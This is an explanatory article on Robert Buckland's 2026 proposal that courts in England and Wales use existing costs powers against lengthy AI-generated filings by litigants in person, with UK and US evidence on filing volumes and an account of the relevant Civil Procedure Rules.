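# Robert Buckland's proposal to use costs orders against AI-generated litigation in England and Wales

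## What did Robert Buckland propose in September 2026?

In September 2026 Sir Robert Buckland urged judges in England and Wales to use their existing powers over legal costs against the long, AI-written documents that people without lawyers now bring to court. Buckland is a barrister and former Conservative MP who was lord chancellor, the government minister responsible for the courts, from 2019 to 2021. He argues that legal documents used to be short because they were expensive to write. AI has removed that expense, and he thinks the risk of having to pay the other side's costs can keep them short instead.

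The lord chancellor runs the Ministry of Justice, funds the courts and has a legal duty to uphold judges' independence. Lord chancellors also headed the judiciary until a 2005 Act of Parliament gave that role to the lord chief justice, so even a serving lord chancellor cannot tell a judge what costs order to make. Buckland was not lord chancellor when he made his proposal. Alex Norris has held the office since 20 July 2026, according to the Bar Council, which represents barristers.

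Buckland had returned to private practice. *Reader's Lecture Night* (2025), a notice from the barristers' society Inner Temple for a lecture he gave there, lists him as head of policy at the London law firm Payne Hicks Beach and a visiting professor at the London School of Economics. In the lecture, *The Future of AI in the Justice System*, he also mentioned his work at DAC Beachcroft, a law firm with many insurers among its clients. Insurers pay to defend a large share of civil claims, so he worked close to people who receive the filings he complained about.

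### Court documents and who pays for them

A litigant in person is someone who conducts a court or tribunal case without a lawyer, and many have little choice. An article in the Law Gazette, the magazine of the solicitors' professional body, describes disputes over children in which the parties often cannot afford a lawyer. It also describes Facebook divorce groups whose members advise one another to save money by using AI.

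In a civil case, each side begins with a statement of case, or pleading, which formally sets out its claim or defence. Witness statements follow, giving each witness's evidence in writing. Before a hearing, the parties may also file skeleton arguments, which are written outlines of their legal points, and lists of the authorities (earlier judgments and statutes) they rely on. The opponent and the judge have to read all of these documents.

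"AI slop" is low-quality text that people produce in bulk with AI. In court, it means documents that are long, repetitive, irrelevant or wrong. The Law Gazette reported a case in which a party who wanted a tribunal to reconsider a decision sent it four documents totalling 47 pages, including grounds, a skeleton argument and an "overview". The judge thought AI had composed them. She found them highly repetitive and in places hard to understand, and said that a single document in the party's own words would have been easier to follow. Slop often, though not always, contains hallucinations, which are false statements produced by AI models, such as citations of cases that do not exist. The other side's lawyers then spend hours looking for those cases.

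Costs, in the legal sense, are the expense of conducting a case, mainly lawyers' fees, which a court can order one side to pay to the other. The general rule in English civil courts is that the loser pays, and judges do not lightly abandon it. 39 Essex Chambers' *3+9=Costs (June 2026 Edition)* (2026), a newsletter by a group of barristers, highlights a High Court decision of May 2026 in which Mr Justice Sweeting wanted "significant reason" before departing from the rule.

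Suppose a claimant files a hundred pages where ten would do, and the defendant's solicitor spends eight extra hours on them at £250 an hour. The defendant now owes the solicitor £2,000 for unnecessary work. If the claimant loses, the ordinary rule already favours making the claimant pay a good part of that. But if the claimant wins, the defendant must bear the cost unless the judge makes an order because of how the claimant behaved. The same is true on the small claims track, the procedure for most claims up to £10,000, where losers usually do not pay the winner's legal fees. Buckland wants judges to be more willing to make such orders.

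### The speech

Buckland spoke in the week of 21 September 2026 at a conference held by Costs Law Reports, a series that publishes judgments about costs. Only extracts of the speech are public. The Law Society Gazette reported it first. Jacqueline So (2026) then reproduced the Gazette's extracts at length in Canadian Lawyer magazine, in *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*.

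The extracts start with a litigant in person who asks an AI system to turn a grievance into a pleading, then uses it to produce witness statements, a skeleton argument and a list of authorities. A human lawyer would eventually tire, feel embarrassed by the volume of material, or decide that the ninth argument was hopeless and drop it. Buckland said that the machine does not tire, the litigant is not embarrassed, and the software has "no instinctive sense that a particular argument is not worth making". The resulting documents look impressive but are mostly unnecessary, and defendants, courts and taxpayers bear the expense of dealing with them.

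Buckland called this "a profound change in the economics of litigation". Prolixity, the lawyer's word for going on too long, used to have a natural brake. Impatient judges were part of it, but so was the fact that "someone had to pay the lawyer to produce submissions". (The press report prints "break", which sounds the same. "Brake" is plainly the sense, since he goes on to say that the courts' power over costs "can and should provide another".)

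Buckland's comparison between lawyers' fees and costs orders is a little loose. Fees did not restrain people who never had a lawyer, so something else must have, presumably the labour of writing and not knowing how to do it. AI has weakened that restraint too, so his conclusion may still hold. A lawyer's bill also grows with every page, and the client can feel it growing, whereas a judge makes a costs order at the end of a hearing or a case, if at all. The order can only restrain people who know beforehand that they might face one, which is perhaps why so much of Buckland's practical advice is about warnings.

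In June 2026, before Buckland made his proposal, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former lord chief justice, warned of unmeritorious litigation on a large scale. In remarks that the Law Gazette published, he said law firms are the easier problem because regulators can hold them to ethical standards. Litigants in person are harder, he said, "because for them this will be cost-free". Thomas suggested looking at what courts charge for access, and expected judges to respond faster than legislatures. Buckland's answer, in effect, is that judges can already use costs orders to make such litigants pay.

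Lord Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court judge, recalled in a speech a few months earlier that his 2016 review of the civil courts had found very poor access to justice for people with small and moderate claims. He attributed this to the disproportionate cost of hiring lawyers and the risk of having to pay the opponent's costs after losing. Buckland proposes to use that risk to deter litigation just as AI has begun to ease the problem of lawyers' fees.

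### What judges would do differently

Buckland saw no need for special costs rules for AI. Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil cases, already allows courts to respond to unreasonable conduct through costs. He wanted it made clear that "AI-generated conduct is still conduct within the meaning of those rules". This is a modest request legally, because sending a court 200 pages is the sender's conduct whatever drafted them, and it is hard to imagine a judge holding otherwise. His larger request was for courts to change their habits. He said they need discretion, which "requires the willingness to use it".

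Buckland discouraged his audience from disparaging litigants in person, many of whom cannot afford legal help. In discussing who should face costs orders, he distinguished uninformed use of AI from irresponsible use. He said that someone who believes a wrong proposition from a chatbot may need some education, but someone who keeps relying on an authority after learning that it does not exist is "behaving very differently".

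People can easily fall into the uninformed group. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's summary, *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025), the judges' own guidance warns that public chatbots draw on non-authoritative material, often skewed towards American law, and that their answers may be biased, out of date or invented. A tenant suing over a deposit probably can't spot an American doctrine in an English pleading, though a judge can.

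Buckland distinguishes litigants by what they know, which works well for fake citations. Somebody can check whether a case exists and tell the litigant, whose response then helps show whether they are uninformed or reckless. The distinction works much less well for length, Buckland's main complaint, because nobody can look up whether a given page was necessary. A litigant who sincerely thinks every point matters is uninformed in Buckland's sense, but the opponent's bill is the same as if the litigant had been reckless.

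His proposed opening warning partly addresses this. At the start of a case, the court would tell the parties that they may use AI to help generate documents but remain responsible for them. They must make sure the contents are accurate, confirm that the authorities are real, and examine the factual statements. They must also remove irrelevant or repetitive material and check that each document is proportionate, which roughly means no bigger than the dispute warrants. The court could add that it may consider unreasonable expense caused by using AI when it decides costs. Buckland argued that the warning would put litigants on notice and later give the costs judge, who decides how much a party must pay, "a principled basis for acting".

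Parts of this proposal already exist. According to the New Law Journal's *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges* (2025), guidance from April 2025 told judges that when a litigant seems to have used a chatbot to prepare a document, they should ask about it, ask what checks the litigant made, and explain that litigants are responsible for what they file. Judges do this after they have received a document and become suspicious. Buckland would have the court address everyone before they file, cover length and relevance as well as accuracy, and warn of a possible costs order.

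A claimant normally writes the statement of case before any judge has seen the dispute, so a warning from the judge would come too late for that document. To cover it, the court would have to print the warning on the claim form or show it on the website where people start claims. In the published extracts, Buckland does not say who would give the warning or in what form. These details matter because people skim standard notices, and a judge can more convincingly rely on a warning if the litigant had a real chance to take it in.

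He was blunter with lawyers, telling them "if you put it before the court, you own it." It is no defence that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini wrote the text. He wanted clear statements of responsibility and saw no point in a new rule for every piece of software. This is the least novel part of the speech. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Interim Report and Consultation* (2026), a Civil Justice Council document on using AI to prepare court documents, quotes October 2025 guidance that already makes all legal representatives responsible for the material they put before a court. A lawyer who ignores that guidance faces a regulator and could lose their career. Litigants in person face neither risk, so courts have fewer ways to put pressure on them, and costs orders look more attractive.

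### Had he changed his mind about AI?

For several years, Buckland has argued for more AI in the justice system. In April 2023, he quoted the novelist Douglas Adams on how people's reactions to a technology depend on their age when it appears (*Robert Buckland Lecture to Swindon Philosophical Society*, Buckland, 2023). Insurance Post's *AI and automation must come to the civil courts* reported that, while still an MP, he told insurers that "failing to act" on AI in the courts would be the wrong choice, with "dire consequences".

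Buckland set out his views most fully in the Inner Temple lecture on 8 October 2025. The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime, was almost 80,000 cases, and he wanted agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, to take over routine work as soon as possible. He proposed four tiers of judging. Humans alone would decide serious crimes and constitutional challenges. In moderate cases, AI would help with research and analysis, and a human would make the decision. In minor matters such as traffic offences and small claims, AI would have a greater role under human oversight. Routine uncontested cases would be fully automated, with a right of appeal. He also set out six principles. One was "algorithmic humility", meaning that a system should recognise the limits of its competence and pass difficult cases to a person. Another was consent, meaning that people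 would at first face an automated process only if they chose it.

In the 2025 lecture, he did not discuss costs orders or the filings of litigants in person, beyond remarking that AI generates a growing share of what lawyers have to read. He was talking mostly about courts using AI, subject to audits, human review and appeals. His 2026 speech was about one party using AI without any such safeguards, and a person can consistently support the court's use while worrying about the party's.

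Buckland expressed some of the same worry in an earlier interview with the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde, *Why AI must be our partner, not our replacement*, apparently from late 2025. He said that he was "not a Luddite" but called it naive to think that AI would make everything easier. He complained that the algorithm wants to please its user and has "an answer for everything", which closely resembles the September speech's description of AI as a tireless drafter that cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. He also expected the legal profession to set the limits on AI without waiting for governments, which is consistent with asking judges to use powers they already hold.

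Buckland had also told Inner Temple that it was unwise to base confident conclusions on the fact that many current models hallucinate. His September argument is mostly consistent with this advice. Better models may stop inventing cases, but a litigant could still use them to produce 47 repetitive pages that somebody would have to read.

Buckland's emphasis did shift. He ended his 2025 lecture at Inner Temple by saying that AI could expand access to justice. Litigants in person who draft their claims with a chatbot are part of that expansion, even if their claims are untidy. The Law Gazette noted that two of the country's most senior judges, the lady chief justice and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the master of the rolls, have praised AI for helping people put a claim into words. In September 2026 Buckland still accepted that litigants may use AI, but he treated the results mainly as an expense to everybody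 else, a concern he had not raised in the lecture.

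## Has AI changed the economics of litigation?

People who say, as Buckland did, that AI has changed the economics of litigation usually mean some mix of three things: drafting has become almost free, documents have become longer, and more people are suing. Drafting has certainly become cheap. Many lawyers say that documents have become longer, but nobody seems to have measured this in England and Wales. Claims are rising too, although most of the recent increase in the county court seems to come from disputes over private parking. The employment tribunals offer better support for the idea that people with chatbots are bringing claims they would once have dropped, but the official statistics leave out the details needed to tell whether this is happening.

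### Drafting and reading

Lord Briggs gave the clearest explanation of the change in costs in his May 2026 speech *AI and Civil Justice*. Someone with reasonable computer skills but no legal training can type out a grievance in any order, and a public chatbot will turn it into "passable Particulars of Claim", the document that sets out the claimant's case. Briggs thought a lawyer would still do it better, but that the chatbot's version was good enough to start a claim. The only costs are a modest subscription and the court's fee for starting the claim. Chatbots also give free legal advice, which Briggs had tried. He expected the invented cases and other mistakes to disappear as the technology improves.

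AI hasn't reduced the work of reading claims nearly as much as the work of drafting them. Briggs said that an AI system may take seconds to advise on a claim and draft it, while court staff and judges typically need "more time by orders of magnitude" just to read and respond to it. Deciding the claim takes even longer.

Before AI, the time it took to write a claim limited how much of a judge's time a person could take up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tenant writes a 20-page claim unaided in ten hours, at half an hour a page, and a judge reads it in 40 minutes, at two minutes a page. The tenant has spent 15 times as long on the claim as the judge. If a chatbot produces the same 20 pages after ten minutes of typing, the judge still needs 40 minutes, which is now four times as long as the tenant spent.

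Courts could cope if they could afford more people to do the reading. Briggs said that ten years ago the civil courts made an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, so hiring staff and judges to handle more fee-paying claims might have made financial sense. The surplus disappeared during the pandemic and has not returned. Taxpayers would now have to fund any expansion, and Briggs doubted that they would want to, especially since the backlog in the criminal courts is a higher priority for Ministry of Justice funding. He therefore predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims, with no extra staff or judges to deal with them.

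The argument about the surplus is a little hasty. It depends on whether each additional claim costs the court more than the fee it brings in, which must vary enormously. An uncontested debt claim probably costs very little to process, but a rambling dispute between neighbours, with a litigant in person on each side, could cost many times its fee. So the courts' finances depend on what sort of claims AI brings in as well as how many.

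Reading may also get cheaper, because opponents' lawyers can use AI to summarise long documents and look up their citations. At London International Disputes Week in June 2026, Lord Thomas recalled that lawyers had feared "drowning in material" when email arrived, and had found ways to manage. Paul Rogerson reported in the Law Society Gazette that Thomas expected AI to help control the "avalanche" this time. Still, a solicitor who relies on a summary takes the blame if it misses a good point, and a judge has to understand a case before deciding it. Writing will probably stay much cheaper than reading for some time.

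In a speech earlier in 2026, quoted in the Law Gazette, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the master of the rolls, said he expected "many more civil claims because AI can create them free of charge". He said the availability and cost of lawyers had previously limited the number of claims. People with a problem used to try a lawyer first, if they could find and afford one, but he said they now try ChatGPT or Copilot.

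Vos and Briggs both reasoned sensibly from costs to behaviour, but neither counted anything. Neither assumed that the new claims would be bad. Vos said that AI can turn a mass of documents into an "arguable" claim, meaning one that deserves a hearing. Some of the claims in Briggs's tsunami would come from the people his 2016 review had wanted to help.

### Have documents become longer?

In England and Wales, the evidence that documents have grown is almost entirely testimony, much of it collected by the Law Gazette. The owner of a family law firm described wading through a litigant's list of ChatGPT citations "that are all rubbish". David Robinson, co-owner of the firm Wildcat Law, complained of long, "waffly" emails with no real point of law, and of letters that apply American legal principles and even procedure. He had seen hallucinations from other solicitors as well as from litigants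 in person. Richard Dawson, who advises law firms on AI, described a district judge receiving a fluent 17-page position statement with fictitious case law at 9.04 on a Monday morning, apparently as a typical scene rather than a particular case.

American lawyers tell similar stories. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, someone who worked at a Minneapolis firm acting for defendants recalls "longer complaints, more motions" and filings that looked more and more professional while remaining legally unsound. ("Pro se" is the American term for litigants in person, and a complaint is the document that starts a case there.)

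There is no particular reason to disbelieve these people, and judges have described similar examples, such as the 47 pages sent to a tribunal. But most of the witnesses act for the opponents of litigants in person or sell advice about AI. Solicitors are also more likely to remember a 17-page statement than a two-page one. And litigants in person could be long-winded before chatbots existed, so long documents from 2026 don't show how much has changed.

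Court papers had been multiplying for decades, and lawyers were writing them. Briggs recalled that when he became a barrister in 1978 there were no word processors or skeleton arguments. Judges did no reading before the hearing, because everything was read out in court. The growth since then suggests that people file more paper when it becomes easier to produce, as Buckland fears. But it does not fit the other half of his theory, because clients were paying lawyers by the hour for much of that time and the expense did not stop the growth.

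The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the United States, where Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, matched 46 million docket entries to federal civil cases. A docket is the court's list of filings, responses, orders and other events in a case. In cases with a self-represented party, the average number of entries in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025, a 38% increase.

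This is decent evidence that litigants are filing more often, or at least provoking more activity. It is weaker evidence that filings are getting longer, because a single entry may be a one-line order or a hundred-page motion. Shah and Levy also found that entries rose by 23% in cases where the parties had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, and they suspect that lawyers are using AI too. If so, legal fees no longer do much to limit filings even by people who pay them, since a lawyer can now produce more paper in an hour.

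The increase among self-represented parties came almost entirely in the kinds of case that people often brought alone before AI, such as civil rights claims, where entries per case rose from 16.4 to 24.3. In the kinds that people usually left to lawyers, such as patent disputes, they rose from 19.0 to 19.2. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI drafting tools were responsible, since they help most in cases where most of the work is writing.

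*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that self-represented plaintiffs had written since ChatGPT appeared, excluding those on a court's standard form. Complaints with signs of AI drafting had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 for the others. In a 5,000-word complaint, that is 30 citations instead of 22, and a careful opponent has to look up every one. The comparison covers only citation density, so it doesn't show whether plaintiffs who use AI write more.

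### Claims in the county court

The phrase "legal spam" gained attention at London International Disputes Week, where the keynote speaker was Sean West, co-founder of a company that applies AI to geopolitics. According to Rogerson, West told hundreds of disputes lawyers that generative AI makes legal action "effectively free". He predicted that people would file hundreds of thousands of claims against corporations in the way that criminals send phishing emails, hoping that one gets through. "Effectively free" is an exaggeration, because claimants in the civil courts still have to pay a fee and attend hearings.

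The conference also heard about a general counsel, the head lawyer of a large corporation, who said employment claims against the business had risen from 1,000 to 10,000 in a single year. Rogerson's report names neither the lawyer nor the company, and the figure is hard to reconcile with official statistics. Employment tribunals received about 14,000 more claims from individuals in 2025/26 than in the year before. If the company's 9,000 extra claims were all individual claims in British tribunals in that year, they would account for nearly two-thirds of the national increase. The figure more likely covers several countries, or includes group claims, internal grievances and threatening letters. The anecdote shouldn't be used as evidence of how much the number of claims has grown.

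Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reported that the county court, which hears most civil cases in England and Wales, received 571,250 new claims between April and June 2026. That was 11% more than a year earlier and the most in any quarter since quarterly statistics began in 2009.

But the Ministry of Justice thought that claims over parking on private land had probably caused the rise. Claims worth less than £500 rose by 21% to 245,000, accounting for about three-quarters of the overall increase. The claimants are mostly companies pursuing drivers for unpaid charges, presumably with standard forms that they could produce in bulk long before ChatGPT. Most of the drivers write nothing in reply, and 94% of the quarter's 368,000 judgments were default judgments, which a claimant usually gets because the defendant has not responded.

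The long-term figures are also less dramatic than the latest quarter's. The table combines figures from the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025), which go back to 2000, with 2025 figures from its *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

| Year | Claims | Claims that defendants contested | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2,115,000 | 292,000 | 63,000 |
| 2012 | 1,394,000 | 260,000 | 47,000 |
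| 2018 | 2,074,000 | 298,000 | 59,000 |
| 2022 | 1,539,000 | 250,000 | 54,000 |
| 2024 | 1,731,000 | 260,000 | 49,000 |
| 2025 | 1,938,000 | 279,000 | 54,000 |

Claimants brought more than 2 million claims in 2006 and again in each year from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots could draft them. The total fell by over a third in 2020, during the pandemic, which means that much of the growth since then is recovery. But claimants brought 1.1 million claims in the first half of 2026, and if the second half matches it, the year will be the busiest since at least 2000.

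Contested claims are closer to what Buckland was worried about, because both sides have to write something. Defendants contested 279,000 claims in 2025, fewer than the 339,000 in 2007 or the roughly 298,000 annually before the pandemic. In April to June 2026 the number rose by 15% to 82,000, according to the Law Gazette, slightly faster than claims as a whole. The figures are consistent with drivers using chatbots to fight parking charges, but also with parking companies suing more people who have a decent defence.

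Long AI-written documents have not yet visibly slowed the county court. Over the year, the median wait for a trial fell by about six weeks for the larger claims, to 55.9 weeks, and rose by less than a week for small claims, to 41 weeks. Opponents may well be paying for a lot of useless reading, however.

The Ministry of Justice also publishes figures on who has a lawyer, and they don't fit Buckland's account very well. In claims that defendants contested between October and December 2025, both sides had lawyers in 39%, only the claimant in 41% and only the defendant in 3%, leaving 17% in which neither did. So about 58% of defendants had no lawyer, compared with 20% of claimants, and some of those claimants may be businesses that handle their own cases.

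The litigant in Buckland's speech was a claimant, but litigants in person in the county court are nearly three times as likely to be defendants as claimants. These defendants may file defences that are much too long, but they do not add to the number of claims.

### Claims in the tribunals

Employment tribunals, which hear workers' claims against employers, charge no fee to start a claim. Drafting was therefore a large part of the cost of bringing one, so if cheap drafting increases claims in any court or tribunal, it should do so in these.

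Employment tribunals are receiving more claims. Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026) reported that they received 50,000 single claims, each brought by one person alone, in the year to March 2026. This was 39% more than in the previous year, according to the law firm Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) recorded another 14,000 in the following quarter, 28% more than a year earlier but slightly fewer than in the previous quarter. The backlog of single claims reached 70,000, the highest on record.

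Multiple claims, in which several people sue over the same matter, fell by contrast, down 40% in 2025/26 to 44,000. In total, tribunals received roughly a seventh fewer claims than the year before. One dispute with a big employer can change the number of multiple claims by thousands, so single claims are a better guide to what individuals are doing. Even so, anyone who cites record employment claims should specify which kind.

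In *Employment Tribunal claims are rising rapidly*, Yavnik Ganguly of the employment law firm didlaw attributed a 54% rise in single claims in an earlier quarter to more whistleblowing and discrimination cases, together with unrepresented people using AI to prepare claims. AI's role is plausible because a discrimination claim requires the claimant to fit events into legal categories, which is hard for a layperson and which chatbots do well. But this is a law firm's opinion, and the tribunal statistics don't record whether a claimant used AI.

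Before suing, a worker normally has to notify Acas, the public body that tries to settle workplace disputes, and a notification takes much less writing than a claim. If AI had only made claims easier to draft, claims should have risen while notifications stayed flat. Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* recorded a 40% rise in individual cases between July 2023 and September 2025. So more workers were starting disputes even before the stage where drafting matters. AI advice that they had a case could still have encouraged them, but a worse job market or harsher employers could also have led to more disputes.

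Claims seem to have grown faster than notifications, since they rose by nearly as much in one year as notifications did in more than two. Drafting may therefore have had some effect of its own, though the comparison is only rough because the periods differ.

One way to test this would be to check whether the extra claimants have lawyers, but the Ministry of Justice has suspended its annual figures on representation in employment tribunals and on the costs that tribunals award. The tribunals began moving single claims to a new computer system in July 2022, and officials are still trying to combine its records with the old ones. The gap in the figures covers almost exactly the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

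Challenges to public bodies are rising as well. People brought 46,000 appeals about social security and child support in April to June 2026, up from 30,000 a year earlier and the most since late 2019. Legal Futures reported that applications for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, rose by 42% to 1,328. Applications outside immigration and asylum were the highest since quarterly reporting of them began in 2007.

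Claimants won 60% of the benefits appeals that reached a hearing, the same share as a year earlier. This is a rough test of quality, since the share should fall if AI is leading people to bring hopeless appeals. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an appeal takes 37 weeks on average. Most of the cases that tribunals decided in spring 2026 began the previous summer or autumn, when the number of appeals had barely started to rise. Better evidence should be available in 2027.

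### Evidence from American courts

The best studies of filing numbers come from the US federal courts, which have recorded for decades whether each party has a lawyer. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. Self-represented parties appeared in about 11% of cases each year, even through a financial crisis and several changes of government. The share then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 financial year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly level.

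Cohen-Sasson examined about 2.8 million filings and found nearly the same thing. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 54.7% more cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, while represented filings fell by 3.2%. The two teams worked separately but used the same government database, so their studies provide one good count rather than two independent ones.

Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on a random sample of 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, including some written by lawyers. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Shah and Levy say this does not prove that AI caused the rise in filings, because everyone got access to the technology at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

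Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the original paper still gives AI too much credit for the rise, which started in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt was growing. It adds that US federal agencies cut back their enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. It also objects that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on legal documents and on writing by people whose first language isn't English.

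Self-represented plaintiffs were already bringing a growing share of cases before ChatGPT's release. By Cohen-Sasson's count, they brought about 13% of cases in the last four quarters before the release, compared with 11.3% over the whole period from 2008 until then. But their share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year over that period, and by about three points a year afterwards.

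The argument about debt is weaker. People who can't pay their debts mostly get sued, so they should appear as defendants, but Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who almost doubled from about 19,700 a year to 39,200. Hard times may lead some people to sue. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a critic, Tashea, who points out that self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession. That rise was nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a small fraction of the recent increase.

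Reduced federal enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the rise to 14.5% in the financial year ending September 2024. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI. The sample leans towards lawyers' work, so it is a weaker test of how the detector treats people writing in a second language. AI probably brought many of these plaintiffs to court, though nobody can say how many.

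The merit of their cases is less clear. Cohen-Sasson found that, among complaints not on standard forms, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. The AI-drafted cases also tended to end earlier. These findings do not show that AI made anybody's case worse, because they cover only finished cases and people who turn to a chatbot may have weaker cases to begin with.

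Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes barely changed across all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, with dismissals making up about 60% before AI and 63% after. Because there were so many more cases, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. AI drafting seems to have brought in more people both with and without worthwhile claims, in about the same proportions as before.

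The new plaintiffs do not look like habitual litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the free-form complaints with signs of AI drafting came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the rest. The new plaintiffs are not especially poor either, as the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release.

The same may not happen in English courts. American federal courts do not normally make the loser pay the winner's lawyers, so plaintiffs there did not face the deterrent that Buckland relies on. The comparison with employment tribunals is closer, because there too each side usually pays its own lawyers.

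### What else could explain the rise?

Cuts to legal aid are the usual explanation for litigants in person in England and Wales. In 2013, Parliament removed public funding from most private family disputes and many civil ones. This helps to explain why so many people have no lawyer, but it happened nearly a decade before ChatGPT and can't by itself explain why tribunal claims jumped in 2025. AI probably adds to the effect of the cuts, because chatbots offer help to people the cuts left without it.

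Ganguly noted that claims were surging before the Employment Rights Act 2025 had taken full effect, so the new rights it gives workers may explain only part of the rise. Publicity about the Act may also have made workers more aware of the rights they already had. The Act should generate more claims as its remaining provisions come into force, which will make any effect of AI even harder to isolate.

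Tribunal backlogs have grown partly because tribunals are finishing fewer cases. In 2025/26 employment tribunals received 50,000 single claims and finished 26,000, 12% fewer than they finished the year before. If new claims had stayed at the previous year's level of about 36,000, the backlog would still have grown by about 10,000. The rise in claims therefore accounts for most of the growth, about 14,000 of the 24,000 claims added.

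AI can make an appeal easier to write, but the number of appeals also depends on government decisions. Immigration and asylum appeals fell by 21% in the year to April–June 2026, even though appellants could use chatbots. The Ministry of Justice linked the earlier surge in those appeals to the Home Office's work on its backlog of old asylum claims. Benefits appeals must also depend heavily on how many people the government turns down.

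The English figures cannot separate these causes because the courts do not record whether a party used AI. Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge found the same problem across the justice system in the Nuffield Foundation's evidence review, *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026). AI is spreading through the courts faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects, and no evaluation covers litigants in person who use it informally.

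Buckland's complaint about length would be fairly easy to check. Researchers with access to court files could count the pages in a few hundred statements of case and skeleton arguments from each year since 2019, and note whether the party filing each one had a lawyer. This would show whether litigants in person are filing longer documents than they used to, even if the researchers didn't know who had used a chatbot.

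## What can judges already do about unreasonable conduct through costs?

Buckland is mostly right that judges need no new rule for larger civil claims. In the High Court, and in county court claims above the small claims limit, they can already penalise even a winning litigant for needless pages. They usually can't do this on the small claims track, and the Court of Appeal confirmed on 31 July 2026, less than two months before Buckland's speech, that the exception is narrow. In employment tribunals and children cases, each side also pays its own lawyers by default. Part 44, the set of rules Buckland relied on, does not govern employment tribunals.

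### The general powers

Section 51 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 gives judges in the county court, the family court, the High Court and the civil division of the Court of Appeal discretion over costs. They have "full power" to decide who pays and how much, and nobody has to prove misconduct first. If no other rules limited this power, a judge in any of these courts could order a litigant to pay the costs caused by poor-quality AI-generated material.

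But Parliament made the discretion over costs subject to rules of court. In *Wagenaar v Weekend Travel*, which the New Law Journal's *Costs* (2014) summarised, the Court of Appeal held that even the "full power" is limited by rules about particular kinds of case. So a judge's options for using costs against AI-generated litigation depend on which rules apply to the claim.

Judges' main power is in rule 44.2 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Under the current text, published by the Ministry of Justice, a judge may depart from the loser-pays rule after considering all the circumstances, including the parties' conduct. Two of the listed aspects of conduct closely fit Buckland's complaint. The first is whether it was reasonable to raise or pursue a particular allegation, which would cover his litigant's hopeless ninth argument. The second is the manner in which a party pursued its case, which would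 cover burying a decent argument in a hundred pages. Conduct does not have to meet a fixed threshold for the judge to consider it.

Suppose a claimant wins £150,000 in a building dispute after filing 300 AI-written pages, most of them irrelevant. The judge could award the claimant only four-fifths of the usual costs, or make the claimant pay what the defendant spent on answering the irrelevant part. The rules favour the first option, because a judge must consider whether a proportion of the whole, or costs up to a certain date, would do before separating out the costs of a distinct part of the case. This is sensible because it is hard to tell afterwards how many hours were spent on which pages.

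Reducing the costs awarded to a winning litigant in person may not achieve much, however. Under Ministry of Justice rule 46.5, litigants in person can recover at most two-thirds of what they could have recovered for a lawyer's work, plus expenses. Unless they can prove a financial loss, they get a set hourly rate for time reasonably spent. Someone who produced 300 pages with a chatbot in an afternoon can claim little, so a reduction would take little from them. To have much effect, the judge would have to order the winner to pay some of the loser's costs.

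Once a judge has decided who pays, rule 44.3 governs how much. On the standard basis, the payer owes only costs that are reasonable and proportionate, and gets the benefit of any doubt. On the indemnity basis, costs need not be proportionate, and the party receiving the money gets the benefit of any doubt. Neither basis covers costs that a party incurred unreasonably, so a defendant whose solicitor carefully rebuts obviously baseless arguments page by page may not recover the whole bill.

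Whether costs are proportionate depends on factors including the sum in dispute, the complexity of the case and "any additional work generated by the conduct of the paying party". A £60,000 bill for defending a £100,000 claim might look too high until the defendant shows that a third of it went on reading the claimant's filings. The defendant must show that the claimant caused the extra work, but not that the claimant behaved unreasonably. Where costs are not fixed in advance, this is probably the least controversial way to charge for slop, since the judge only has to recognise why the bill is high. It helps only if the author of the slop already has to pay costs, usually because they lost.

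On the standard basis, a judge who is unsure whether those pages needed ten hours of reading must favour the person who sent them. The indemnity basis reverses this. The rules don't define when judges should use it, but in *Excelsior v Salisbury Hammer Aspden & Johnson* (2002) the Court of Appeal looked for conduct or circumstances that take a case "out of the norm". This creates a problem for Buckland, because if AI makes hundred-page filings common, they may stop being out of the norm. Judges could avoid this by judging litigants by how people should conduct a case, rather than by how most people now do.

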